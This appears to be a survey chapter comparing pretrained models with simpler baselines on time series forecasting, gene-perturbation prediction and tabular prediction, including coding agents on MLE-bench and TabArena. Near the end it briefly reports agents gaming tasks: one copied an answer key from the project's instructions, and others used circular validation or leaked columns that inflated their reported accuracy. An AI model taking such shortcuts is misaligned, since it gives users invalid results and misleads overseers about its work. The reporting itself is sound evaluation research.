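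It is less clear how much leakage inflates the scores of released models. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared Chronos's forecasts for rain gauges in its training data with its forecasts for nearby gauges that weren't in that data. The forecasts for the gauges in the training data were no better. After adjusting for how hard each group was to predict, Yang and colleagues put any advantage below about 6%. Pretraining had probably used each day's rainfall only about once. When they repeated series in further training, most models began to predict those series measurably better after 8 to 80 repetitions. So direct leakage may matter little for data that a model trained on only once, but the rain gauge comparison covers only one kind of data. It can't measure the benefit of training on related series, because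 both groups of gauges recorded much the same weather.

A model cannot have memorised the answers if it is tested on data from after its training. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared forecasting methods on seven groups of series from 2026. Pretrained models won on five: three of Wikipedia page views, one of weather and one of air quality. On electricity data, a classical method called Theta ranked first, though the best pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, no method clearly beat any other, including the seasonal naive method. TimesFM-3 was released after the test period began, but the other pretrained models also beat the classical methods on the five groups.

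The largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best pretrained model's error was 28% below that of the best classical method. Wikipedia page views also make up much of TimesFM's training data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that the TimesFM models led the Chronos models by much more on Wikipedia than elsewhere. Such familiarity with the data helps someone forecasting web traffic, but it is little evidence of how well the model would forecast a hospital's admissions.

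### 7,200 series that no model could have memorised

Generating the test data solves the problem of memorised series. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods on 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes, with 200 series for each process at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values). ARIMA or exponential smoothing has exactly the right form for five of the processes. Neither suits three others: a sudden jump in level, growth that levels off, and intermittent demand, in which most values are zero. For the ninth, ARIMA correctly models the average but not the changing volatility.

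Each method forecast the next 12 values. The classical methods received the correct season length, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw numbers. Ebrahim and colleagues set the design and five hypotheses before making any forecasts, but didn't register the plan externally. The results didn't fully support any of the hypotheses.

TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and a classical method had the lowest in the other 20. Automatic ARIMA was its closest rival. TimesFM-3 was significantly better in 11 combinations and significantly worse in 9. The table shows each method's error divided by that of the best method for the same combination.

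| Method | Median | Worst case | Worst case without series of two seasonal cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 was never far behind the best method. Automatic ARIMA did worst on seasonal series with two yearly cycles (24 monthly values), where it never chose a seasonal model and TimesFM-3's error was 42% lower than its own. But with four or more cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on series from a seasonal ARIMA process.

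#### How far the result extends

Ebrahim and colleagues chose the worst-case measure after seeing the forecasts, so it needs more scrutiny than the planned comparisons. TimesFM-3 kept its advantage on this measure when they varied the processes' parameters and added outliers: its worst case rose to at most 1.56, while every classical method's was at least 2.09. But the gap disappeared when the classical methods had to detect the season themselves. This happened because the seasonal naive method lost the information that had made it the best on the shortest series, which lowered the standard for the other methods. Automatic ARIMA's own forecasts of those series had not improved.

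Four other pretrained models had larger worst cases than TimesFM-3, ranging from 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5 to 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. TimesFM-3's advantage also depends on the horizon. At 25 to 48 steps ahead, automatic ARIMA had a smaller worst case than TimesFM-3, 1.41 against 1.80, even when the process that levels off is excluded. Some series from that process had already settled near 200, yet TimesFM-3 predicted a fall to 128 by step 48.

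TimesFM-3's apparent advantage on intermittent demand came from the error measure used. Its mean absolute scaled error (MASE) was 22–27% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method, but forecasting zero for every month gave a lower error still, even though a shop that followed that forecast would never restock.

#### Checks on real data

Ebrahim and colleagues also ran TimesFM-3 on 1,000 monthly series from M4. Its error was 0.862 times that of a simple benchmark, about level with the entries that placed fifth to seventh in 2018. The top four entries scored between 0.831 and 0.849, and automatic ARIMA scored 0.891. Most of the series were long, and when each method received only the last 24 months, TimesFM-3's lead over automatic ARIMA grew from about 1% to 11%, as the simulation would suggest.

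M4 is public, so TimesFM-3 may have trained on some of it. A cleaner test used 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data. Automatic ARIMA had an average MASE of 0.540 and TimesFM-3 had 0.607, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few large misses raised TimesFM-3's average. For example, it extended the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates much too far.

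Simpler methods sometimes take more computing time than deep learning. Automatic ARIMA took about 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, while TimesFM-3 took about 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor with 12 threads. However, TimesFM-3's licence prohibits commercial use, so a business would need a separate agreement or another model.

### When does a pretrained forecaster pay?

In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) looked for the break-even point, the least training data a classical method needs to match the best pretrained model. They trained seasonal naive, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost on 2% to 100% of the available history in 30 public datasets.

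| Result | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model ahead at every size tested | 16 |
| Classical method catches up with at most 5% of the data | 6 |
| Classical method catches up with 20% or more | 8 |

For seasonal series with fewer than 700 training values, Jerome and Simon recommend starting with a pretrained model and checking again as data accumulate. Ten of their datasets were of this kind. With less than 20% of the history, classical methods did worse than pretrained models on four and had too few values to be fitted on the other six. With more history, classical methods caught up on five. On one set of monthly series, ARIMA eventually reached an error of 0.60, compared with 2.06 for the best pretrained model.

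Where that rule doesn't apply, they recommend a quick trial on 5–10% of the data, because simple properties of a dataset didn't predict which approach would forecast better. They advise against fine-tuning on short series. A light form of fine-tuning made the best forecast more than 5% worse on 11 of the 30 datasets and more than 5% better on three.

The count of 16 may overstate how well the pretrained models perform. The datasets are public and may overlap with the models' training data, and Jerome and Simon didn't tune the classical methods. They also fitted XGBoost to raw values, although trees can't follow a trend beyond the range of their training data. On the other hand, the study used Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama, which are all older than TimesFM-3.

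### What simple methods gain from their assumptions

A formula such as ARIMA has only a few parameters, so a short series can be enough to estimate them if the formula's assumptions are true. Ebrahim and colleagues tested this by giving ARIMA the exact form of the process, so that it had to estimate only the parameters. This version beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 combinations. Automatic ARIMA had to estimate the form too from the same data, which raised its error by 10–14% on the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes when there were only 24 values.

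True assumptions are therefore not enough when the data are too short to identify or fit the right model. The clearest case is AutoETS on two years of monthly data from an exponential smoothing process with a yearly pattern. The right model was among its options, but it never chose a seasonal one, and its error was 2.7 times that of the seasonal naive method. Describing 12 monthly effects takes about a dozen parameters, and automatic selection penalises extra parameters heavily when it has only 24 values.

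Noise alone doesn't favour simple methods. Jerome and Simon expected simple methods to catch up soonest on noisy series, where a pretrained model has little to transfer, but found the opposite. The six cases where they caught up early were mostly smooth series that change slowly, such as exchange rates and wind-farm output. In such data the near future closely resembles the present, and a method needs very little history to make forecasts on that basis.

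A pretrained model uses assumptions learned from many other series. These help when a series is too short to show its own pattern, but they can be less precise than a formula that fits the process exactly. Real series rarely follow one formula so closely, which may be why automatic ARIMA's 21–24% lead on simulated seasonal data did not carry over to M4.

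## Predicting how cells respond to gene changes

Pretraining helped neural networks overtake older methods on most tables and many time series. Biologists hoped it would also help predict how a cell reacts when one of its genes is switched off or turned up. By 2024 they had several networks pretrained on data from millions of cells. A comparison published in August 2025 found that none of these networks consistently beat simple sums and averages, and researchers have since disagreed about whether the result reflects weak networks or flawed scoring.

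### What the models have to predict

A cell copies its active genes into RNA, so counting RNA molecules shows how active each gene is, which biologists call its expression. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a chosen gene down or up in each of many thousands of cells, then count the RNA from thousands of genes in every cell. Counting destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after the change. Instead, they average all the cells with the same change, or perturbation, and compare them with the average of untreated control cells. A model must predict thousands of values for each perturbation, rather than one label per row as in the biomedical tables discussed earlier.

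Many drugs block the protein that a gene encodes, so turning the gene down gives a rough preview of the drug's effect. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), written by three researchers at the drug company Pfizer, describes modelling how cells respond to gene changes as a key area of pharmaceutical research. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, and the same change can have different effects in different kinds of cell. No laboratory can test every combination, but a reliable model could suggest which experiments to run.

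### Seven deep networks against sums and averages

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep networks, GEARS and CPA. Three of the foundation models were not designed to predict the effects of gene changes, so the researchers added a linear step that converts their output into gene expression values.

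The first test was about pairs of genes. In an experiment by Norman and colleagues, researchers had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs in K562 cells, a line of leukaemia cells. The networks trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. One baseline predicted no change from the control cells. The other added up the two single effects:

prediction for A and B together = *y*(A) + *y*(B) − *y*(control)

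Each *y* is the logarithm of a measured gene's expression. Suppose the value is 2.0 in control cells, 2.5 after turning up A and 1.8 after turning up B. The effects are +0.5 and −0.2, so the predicted value after turning up both is 2.5 + 1.8 − 2.0 = 2.3. Adding logarithms multiplies the underlying amounts, so if A doubles a gene's expression and B triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold increase.

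All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this rule, which uses no data on pairs. The rule is hard to beat because exceptions are rare. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked for cases in which a measured gene's response to a pair clearly differed from the sum, and found 5,035 among 124,000 possibilities, or about 4%. The networks were no better at finding these exceptions than the no-change baseline, which amounts to assuming that the two effects always cancel out. For most measured genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT each made the same prediction for every perturbation.

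The second test was about single genes that the training data never perturbed, in K562 cells and in RPE1 cells, which come from the retina. The simplest baseline predicted the average expression across all training perturbations, whichever gene was the target. The other was a linear model:

*Y* ≈ *G W P*ᵀ + *b*

*Y* has one row for each measured gene and one column for each perturbed gene, and *b* holds the average of each row. *G* describes each measured gene with ten numbers, chosen so that genes whose expression rises and falls together get similar numbers. *P* describes each perturbed gene in the same way, and *W* is a grid of 100 weights that links *G* and *P*. A gene that nobody has perturbed still appears among the measured genes, so the model can take its ten numbers from *G*. If every weight in *W* were zero, the prediction would be *b*.

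None of the networks in this test consistently beat either baseline. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues left out two of the seven, scFoundation and CPA, because they were unsuitable for the data or the task. They asked the networks' developers to check the code, but used only four datasets and mostly default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. But in *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) similarly found that simple averages performed comparably to CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets.

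Weak baselines had hidden the problem, as they had with recommender systems. For changes to single genes, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS with CPA, a prediction of no change, and a model that spreads effects along an estimated gene network, but not with a prediction of the average response.

### Were the measures at fault?

The main reply was *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Shift Bioscience, a British biotechnology company, and the University of Toronto. It argued that common measures give high scores to the average response for two reasons. First, almost any perturbation changes some of the same genes, so the average resembles every individual response. Second, most genes barely change, so an error measure that counts all genes equally rises only slightly when a prediction is wrong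 about the few that matter.

In an invented example with four measured genes, turning off gene A or gene B has the same effect on the first two and opposite effects on the other two. The average response predicts the shared effects perfectly but contains no information specific to gene A. A hypothetical model predicts the specific effects correctly but misjudges the shared ones.

| Measured gene | Real change, A off | Real change, B off | Average response | Model's prediction for A |
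|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +6 |
| 2 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

These are the scores for A:

| Measure | Average response | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the real change (higher is better) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Weighted squared error (lower is better) | 1.0 | 0 |

The average scores best on the first two measures, although it predicts the same response for A and B. The third measure uses the weighting that Mejia and colleagues proposed. A gene gets more weight the more its response to this perturbation differs from its response to other perturbations. Genes 1 and 2 get no weight, and genes 3 and 4 get half each.

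The best evidence that the usual measures are misleading comes from a check that involves no model. Mejia and colleagues split the cells for each perturbation in half and used one half to predict the other. That prediction is a real measurement of the right answer, so it should beat any uninformative guess. In a large K562 dataset with 32 cells in each half, it came first with the weighting, but on ordinary squared error it did worse than both the average response and the control cells, because averages over so few cells are noisy.

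The choice of measure also affects training. GEARS learns by reducing an error that counts all genes equally, which encourages it to predict something close to the average. Mejia and colleagues retrained it on the weighted error. On pairs of genes, the median share of weighted variation it explained rose from about zero to 0.56. On unseen single genes the gain was smaller, and GEARS beat the average when the test covered only the 5% of perturbations with the most changed genes. The researchers didn't retrain a linear model this way, so the experiment doesn't show whether a deep network was necessary.

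Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, extended the argument to 14 datasets and 13 measures. They call a measure well calibrated if it clearly separates good predictions from uninformative ones. On such measures, deep models beat the average response, the control cells and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive rule.

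Weighted measures also have problems. In the example, the model gets a perfect weighted score despite large errors on half of the genes. *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, a November 2025 talk by Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, lists the strengths and weaknesses of each option. For instance, scoring only the genes that change most leaves out every gene that a model should predict will stay the same. Measuring changes relative to the average perturbed cell removes the shared response but makes it unclear what a good baseline would be.

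### New genes in a familiar cell line

Two studies from late 2026 revisited the problem of unseen genes. *AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) took the 100 measured genes that responded most strongly to each perturbation, counted how many a method predicted to move in the right direction, and subtracted the count for the average response. The best method was kernel ridge regression, which is not a neural network and used similarities between the perturbed genes' protein sequences. In RPE1 cells, it got about 2.3 more genes right out of 100 than the average response did. It had no detectable advantage in one K562 dataset, and the result for Norman's data was too uncertain to show whether it had one there. A small neural network did no better than the average response on any of the three datasets, but the study didn't test the published deep models.

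Huang and colleagues also found that two measures of distance between distributions stayed exactly the same when they shuffled which change belonged to which gene. A model could therefore score perfectly on both measures by predicting the right changes but assigning each one to the wrong gene.

*The Delta Gap* (Gao, November 2026) tested GEARS on 509 unseen genes in K562 cells. Predicted and real expression had a correlation of 0.977, mostly because highly expressed genes stay highly expressed. For changes from control cells, the correlation was only 0.076, compared with 0.267 for predicting the average response. Training GEARS to match the changes raised its correlation to 0.179, still below the average response. However, the retrained model predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of genes, compared with 57% for the average response.

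Gao's ranking uses the change from control cells, a measure that Mejia and colleagues had criticised for favouring the average, so it doesn't refute them. The study is also small, with 30 cells per perturbation. Gao reports that the retrained model transfers from K562 to a lung cancer line, but that test used Norman's data, which also come from K562 cells.

### Known genes in a new cell line

Other researchers have tried to predict the effect of turning down a gene in one cell line from its known effects in several others. The Arc Institute in California built a transformer called State for this. Adduri, Gautam and colleagues (2026) described it in *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State*, published in *Cell* after a 2025 preprint. Part of State learned from 167 million unperturbed cells. Adduri and colleagues report that State was more accurate than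 earlier methods and identified strong perturbations in kinds of cell for which it had seen no perturbation data. They also introduced Cell-Eval, a set of measures that later studies adopted. Yet when the institute announced State's successor in *Stack*, it still described prediction in entirely new contexts as one of the most fundamental remaining challenges.

Simpler models soon did well on this problem too. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (February 2026) trained models on three cell lines and tested them on K562. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.515 for a linear model that used written gene descriptions, converted into numbers by a language model, and 0.460 for the best deep model.

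In November, Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026) introduced OCCAM, a plain multilayer perceptron with a pretrained first stage. They compared it with State and three other deep models, which they retrained. One test used 611 genes in HepG2, a liver cell line. The training data included each perturbation in other cell lines and other perturbations in HepG2, but not the tested combinations. OCCAM's correlation was 0.400, compared with 0.344 for the next-best network, TxPert, and 0.233 for simply reusing the effect measured in other lines.

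In two cell lines absent from this training, the best method depended on the measure. OCCAM was best at telling perturbations apart, but reusing the effect from other lines gave a higher correlation, and predicting the average control cell gave a smaller error in expression levels. In one of the two lines, embryonic stem cells measured with a different laboratory method, all five deep models had errors at least ten times that of the average control cell.

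*How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026), also from November, took the opposite approach with a linear model called BiPert. It summarises each perturbation's effects in known cell lines as a short list of numbers, then uses perturbations already measured in the new line to learn how those numbers relate to expression changes in that line. The test covered 20% of the knockdowns (genes turned down) in each of four held-out lines. BiPert's average correlation was 0.47, ahead of State and of an earlier linear model at 0.38. TabICL, the pretrained network for tables, reached 0.48 using outside knowledge about genes, but BiPert scored slightly higher on a harder pair of cell lines (0.25 to 0.24).

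A second version of the linear model used a cell's response to predict which gene had been turned down. In four cell lines that were not in the training data, it ranked the right gene in its top ten out of 1,157 candidates 66% of the time, compared with 54% for ExPert, a deep network. But ExPert did much better, by 75% to 44%, on cells from donors whose cells were in the training data under other conditions.

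### Has a network beaten the additive rule?

Bendidi and colleagues also tested OCCAM on 111 of Norman's gene pairs, after training it only on single genes. Its correlation with the real changes was 0.853, compared with 0.833 for the additive rule, and its average error was 16% lower. The lower error is stronger evidence than a win on a weighted measure, because average error counts every gene equally. The additive rule was still better at telling pairs apart and about as good as OCCAM at finding the genes that changed most.

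Some of OCCAM's gain probably comes from smoothing out noise. The additive rule adds two noisy measurements, whereas a network trained on many perturbations can average some of the noise away. On the 36 pairs closest to the additive prediction, OCCAM's error was lower than that of a repeat measurement. But its advantage in correlation was twice as large on the 36 least additive pairs, which suggests it had also learned something about how genes interact.

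### Is the shortage one of data, signal or models?

Both sides of the dispute accept that correlation across whole expression profiles reveals almost nothing about a model's quality, and that a useful model has to beat the average response. The networks tested in 2025 had not shown a reliable advantage on the standard measures. Whether they beat the average depends on how much weight a measure gives to the part of the response specific to each gene change. It is less clear whether deep models beat good linear ones, because which does better depends on both the measure and the kind of test. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, describes the question as unsettled and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use.

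Part of the difficulty is weak signal, which also produced the tie in predicting families' lives. In the HepG2 test, the changes measured in one half of the cells had a correlation of only 0.37 with those measured in the other half. This limit isn't permanent, because measuring more cells per perturbation would reduce the noise.

The right data are also scarce. When Huang and colleagues trained on about 87 perturbed genes, their best method did no better than the average, but its lead grew steadily as they raised the number to 871. Data from millions of unperturbed cells seem to be a poor substitute. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that their linear model benefited little from gene descriptions taken from scGPT or scFoundation, but it became the most accurate method in their single-gene test when it used descriptions of perturbations taken from experiments in another cell line.

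Models could still make better use of the data they have. For each unseen gene, Gao used the right answer to pick the training perturbations with the most similar effects, then averaged those effects. This reached a correlation of 0.59, far above any real prediction. It is an upper bound, since a real forecaster wouldn't have the answer, but it shows that the training data often contained close matches that GEARS failed to identify. Larger or more elaborate networks don't seem to be the solution, because a plain perceptron and a linear model have done so well against transformers. Changing what GEARS was trained to predict helped more, and so did information about what each gene does.

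## Language models on tables, with and without tools

Most of the models compared so far do one job each. General language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini accept almost any request in text, so anyone can paste in a table and ask for predictions. The quality of those predictions depends heavily on whether the model can run code.

### Methods, models and systems

A training method trails a simpler one when it produces worse predictors from the same data, as training networks from scratch did compared with boosted trees. A model trails when a particular trained network does worse on its own. A system trails when a model does worse even with tools, such as the ability to write and run a program and read its output.

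Xu and colleagues formally distinguish a model from a system. A system chooses an action, carries it out, takes in the result, and repeats this until it gives its prediction. The unaided model is the special case in which the only action allowed is to answer immediately.

A gap at one level needn't appear at the others. By 2026, transformers pretrained on artificial tables predicted best on most small tables, yet a language model, also a pretrained transformer, can still do worse than the nearest-neighbour method on such data. With a Python interpreter, the same language model can run the nearest-neighbour method itself. Even a system with the best available predictor can give bad answers, for example because it tested the predictor on the wrong rows.

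### Claude reads a table unaided

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, on small tables. Each message contained the training rows, their labels and the test rows as plain text, and Claude had to label every test row in one reply, without tools. The paper compared Claude with eight standard classifiers, including nearest neighbours, logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting.

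Rescaled accuracy is 0 for always guessing the most common class and 1 for the best of the eight classifiers. If that guess is right 60% of the time and the best classifier 90%, a model that is right 72% of the time scores 0.4. Claude averaged 0.42 across 11 datasets, with a raw accuracy of 64%.

#### Datasets the model already knew

The study began with 19 datasets, 17 of them classics that appear in many textbooks and tutorials. To test whether Claude had memorised them, Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every example of one class from the training rows, then asked for the labels of the removed examples. For the iris data, this means showing flowers of two species and asking about the third. A method that learns only from the rows it receives never sees the missing label, so it scores zero, as all eight classifiers did. Claude recovered the labels almost perfectly for iris and a breast cancer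 dataset, and mostly for datasets on wines and banknotes.

The researchers dropped all four, along with four datasets on which no classifier beat guessing. Memory may not explain everything, though, because the instructions in the main runs mentioned classes 0 and 1. A model that saw only class 0 could notice that the test rows looked different and answer 1. In that case, the filter may have removed some successes that didn't depend on memory. The iris and banknote tables also have only four columns each, and Claude did best on narrow tables.

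#### Five possible causes

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away from the other in five steps | The classifiers succeeded at full separation; Claude got about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy |
| Plain text hides the columns | Add the right answer as one more column | Claude found and copied it almost perfectly at most table widths, up to 60 columns |
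| Long numbers are hard to read | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No effect |
| Too many answers in one reply | Ask about a half or a quarter of the test rows at a time | Score unchanged, at 0.41 in both cases |
| Too many columns | Mix the data into different numbers of columns | Claude got worse as columns were added; no classifier did |

In the last experiment, each new column is a randomly weighted sum of the original ones. For example, four new columns with the weights (0.5, 0.3), (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.4) would turn the point (2, 1) into 1.3, 1.9, 1.1 and 1.2. Any two of these numbers are enough to work out the original point, so the wider table contains the same information.

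On the 11 datasets, Claude's score fell by about 0.009 for each extra column, while the classifiers' scores stayed flat or rose. From about 16 columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than guessing the most common class. The researchers then expanded 20 artificial tasks with two coordinates each to as many as 64 columns. Claude's score again fell quickly, and the classifiers' scores didn't. This second test better isolates the effect of adding columns, because the underlying problem was the same at every width.

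Claude can read a column but struggles to combine many of them, and it isn't clear what method it uses instead. On the two-coordinate tasks, its predictions resembled those of distance-based methods, one of which gave the same answer at 91.6% of the points tested. On the main datasets, the closest of 252 classical models agreed with Claude only 64.8% of the time. Claude's explanations were little help, since the rule it described matched the real pattern in only 6 of the 20 artificial tasks.

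#### How far the result extends

The experiments on the number of columns used a single model. The only other model in the study, Qwen3-235B, was tested just on the two-coordinate tasks, where it also behaved like a distance-based method. Each request had a 60-second time limit, so the study doesn't show what a model could do with much longer reasoning. Garnelo and Czarnecki have some stake in the outcome because they wrote the white paper for Nexus, a tabular foundation model.

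A more important limit is that the columns were labeled with numbers instead of names. A language model has learned a lot about blood pressure and income, but it can't use that knowledge on a column called "17". The result therefore only shows how well Claude finds patterns in numbers, and Claude might do better on tables with informative column names.

This approach can't handle large tables anyway. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens, far more than the million or so that leading Claude models could process at once. At Opus 4.6 prices, one attempt would cost about $80.

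### Agents in data science contests

With tools, the same kind of model can clean a table, fit many predictors and compare their errors. The main test of such agents is MLE-bench, which OpenAI built from 75 past contests on the website Kaggle. Only some of the contests involve tables, and others use images, text or sound. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), engineers chose the 75 from 586 candidates, and an agent gets 24 hours for each contest. The agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the human leaderboard. In a contest with more than 1,000 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10%.

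The share of contests in which the best system won a medal rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026, according to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026). In August, *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reported 80% for a system that runs groups of agents in parallel and passes their findings to the next group. The paper also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8.

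| Time an experienced engineer would need | Contests | Medals, Claude Code | Medals, Praxist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | 22 | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| 2 to 10 hours | 38 | 76.3% | 81.6% |
| Over 10 hours | 15 | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| All | 75 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Praxist used a cheaper model from DeepSeek and cost about $3,000 for all 75 contests, compared with $38,000 for Claude Code. Its lead in quality is less certain, because each system attempted each contest only once, and on the 70 where both had a score, Claude Code did better on 36 and Praxist on 33. Li and colleagues also report the highest-scoring eligible attempt for each contest, whereas human entrants must choose their final submissions before they see the final scores.

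Medals are a crude measure too. *MLE-World* (2026) gives the example of a contest to recognise cacti in aerial photographs, in which 150 teams had a perfect score of 1. An agent that scored 0.99996 would beat about 88% of the entrants but would not win a medal.

#### Is the comparison with people fair?

The human entrants worked on new problems, while the agents worked on old ones whose winning solutions are public and may have been in the language model's training data. *SemPipes* (2026) points out that GPT-4o won no medals in contests launched after 2022, which is consistent with its training data ending in late 2023. *DSGym* (2026) found that agents could still answer many questions from three data science benchmarks correctly without the data files.

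Agents that search the web can find the solutions directly. Jin and colleagues report that the official MLE-bench leaderboard has stopped taking new entries, partly because of concerns like this. They built a stricter test in which an agent could study 148 other contests, none of them influenced by the 12 it would face. Notes drawn from the winning solutions to those 148 more than doubled the agent's average score, which was scaled to make different contests comparable. Agents can therefore learn from related problems without seeing the answers to the test problems, but the experiment doesn't show how much of an ordinary MLE-bench score comes from leaked solutions.

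There is less evidence on tables alone. In *TabFM-Auto*, Fu, Su and colleagues (2026) entered an agent in MLE-bench's eight tabular contests, where it ranked first overall among 14 agents and won four medals. Several of these contests also depend on other files, such as earthquake recordings or the coordinates of molecules, so they test more than prediction from a table.

### "It can just call XGBoost"

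An obvious reply to Garnelo and Czarnecki is that a sensible system would run XGBoost on a table instead of predicting by reading it. Fu and colleagues tested this approach with a coding agent on the 51 TabArena datasets. The agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had six hours per dataset and could choose freely among trees and neural networks, but it could not use TabFM, Google's tabular foundation model. A second agent, TabFM-Auto, used the same language model but always predicted with TabFM, and spent its time improving the input data and adjusting the predictions.

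| Method or system | Uses a language model | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, tuned and blended | no | 1360 |
| LightGBM, tuned and blended | no | 1420 |
| Coding agent with trees and networks | yes | 1469 |
| AutoGluon 1.3 | no | 1490 |
| TabFM | no | 1785 |
| TabFM-Auto | yes | 1980 |

A language model's weakness at reading tables doesn't carry over to a system that can run code. The coding agent was expected to beat tuned XGBoost in about 65% of comparisons. But AutoGluon, a program that automatically combines decision trees and neural networks, did slightly better in four hours without any language model.

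TabFM-Auto improved predictions most when column names were meaningful. On a dataset about the noise of aircraft wings, it identified the columns for frequency, air speed and thickness and added acoustics formulas that combine them, which reduced the error by 17%. Across 17 datasets with recognisable physical, medical or economic quantities, its pipelines cut the error by 7–8%, compared with 2–3% where names were anonymous or generic. Tabular foundation models usually ignore column names, so the language model added information that the predictor did not have.

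The gains don't seem to come from fitting the benchmark too closely. Each agent searched for improvements on one training set per dataset, and Fu and colleagues then scored the result on several train-test splits. Some of the test sets included rows the agent had used in its search, but TabFM-Auto also ranked first when they counted only rows the agent hadn't used.

### Leaked columns and wrong splits

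TabArena and Kaggle both supply a prediction target, a table and a fair final test. In ordinary work, someone has to create these, and mistakes in the setup are harder to detect than a badly tuned model.

In the invented loan table, an agent that predicts default using the lender's loss as a feature will be right every time, because only defaulted loans have a loss. Testing on held-out rows won't reveal the mistake, since those rows include the loss too. But a new applicant has no recorded loss yet, so the model is useless in practice. To notice the leak, the agent has to check when the lender learns each value, because an agent that chooses features only by test score will keep the loss column.

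The right way to split the data also depends on the intended use, which raises the same difficulty. Agents can choose the right split when they are told what will be new in the test data. Jin and colleagues describe a contest to detect comments that break a forum's rules, in which the agent was told that the test would include unfamiliar rules. The agent used a grouped split, holding out one rule at a time to imitate the test.

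The evidence is less encouraging without such a hint. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries of an October study, reports that most agent solutions to 220 data science tasks had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation. Stronger models and more elaborate agents had the same problem. Solutions with leakage also tended to have higher reported accuracy, so choosing an agent by that number can favour one that makes this mistake.

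Research agents show similar faults outside data science. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, a 2026 evaluation on 100 research tasks, 69% of the analyses used circular validation or relied on shortcuts. In one run, the agent copied an answer key from the project's instructions and never read the training data.

*SemPipes* reports that agents often merged the training and test rows before cleaning them, for example to fill missing values with an average across both sets. It suggests that language models may have picked up the habit from the code of Kaggle entrants, who routinely do this because they only need to do well on one fixed test set. However, the paper's observations come from older agents, and it didn't measure how often this happened.

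Whether a step counts as leakage can depend on how the model will be used. On a dataset of employees' requests for access to company resources, TabFM-Auto counted how often each manager, role and resource appeared in the training and test rows combined, which helped cut the error by 25%. It used no test labels, and Fu and colleagues deliberately allowed this. The method would work for a company that reviews a year's requests in one batch, but it would be leakage for one that decides each request as it arrives, because the counts would include future requests.

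Selecting and preparing the datasets for BeyondArena consisted largely of deciding what a table is for and which split suits it. *Beyond IID* reports limited success in using partly and fully automated agents for this work. The agents made up information about datasets and judged them badly, so people checked every result. This is only one team's experience, from the first half of 2026.

People make these mistakes too. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a count of 648 published papers with leakage errors across 30 scientific fields. None of the agent studies described here gave the same tasks to human data scientists, so they show that agents are unreliable at this work but not that they are worse than people.

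Progress may also be slower in data science than in programming. A program that crashes or fails a test gives an agent clear feedback to learn from. The software company Probabl argues in *The path toward Data Scientist Agents that enterprises can trust in production* that data science often lacks such feedback, and that most companies keep their data and code private, which leaves less to train on. Automatic checks could help with part of the problem. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose altering the data in reasonable ways to see whether an agent can still tell signal from noise.

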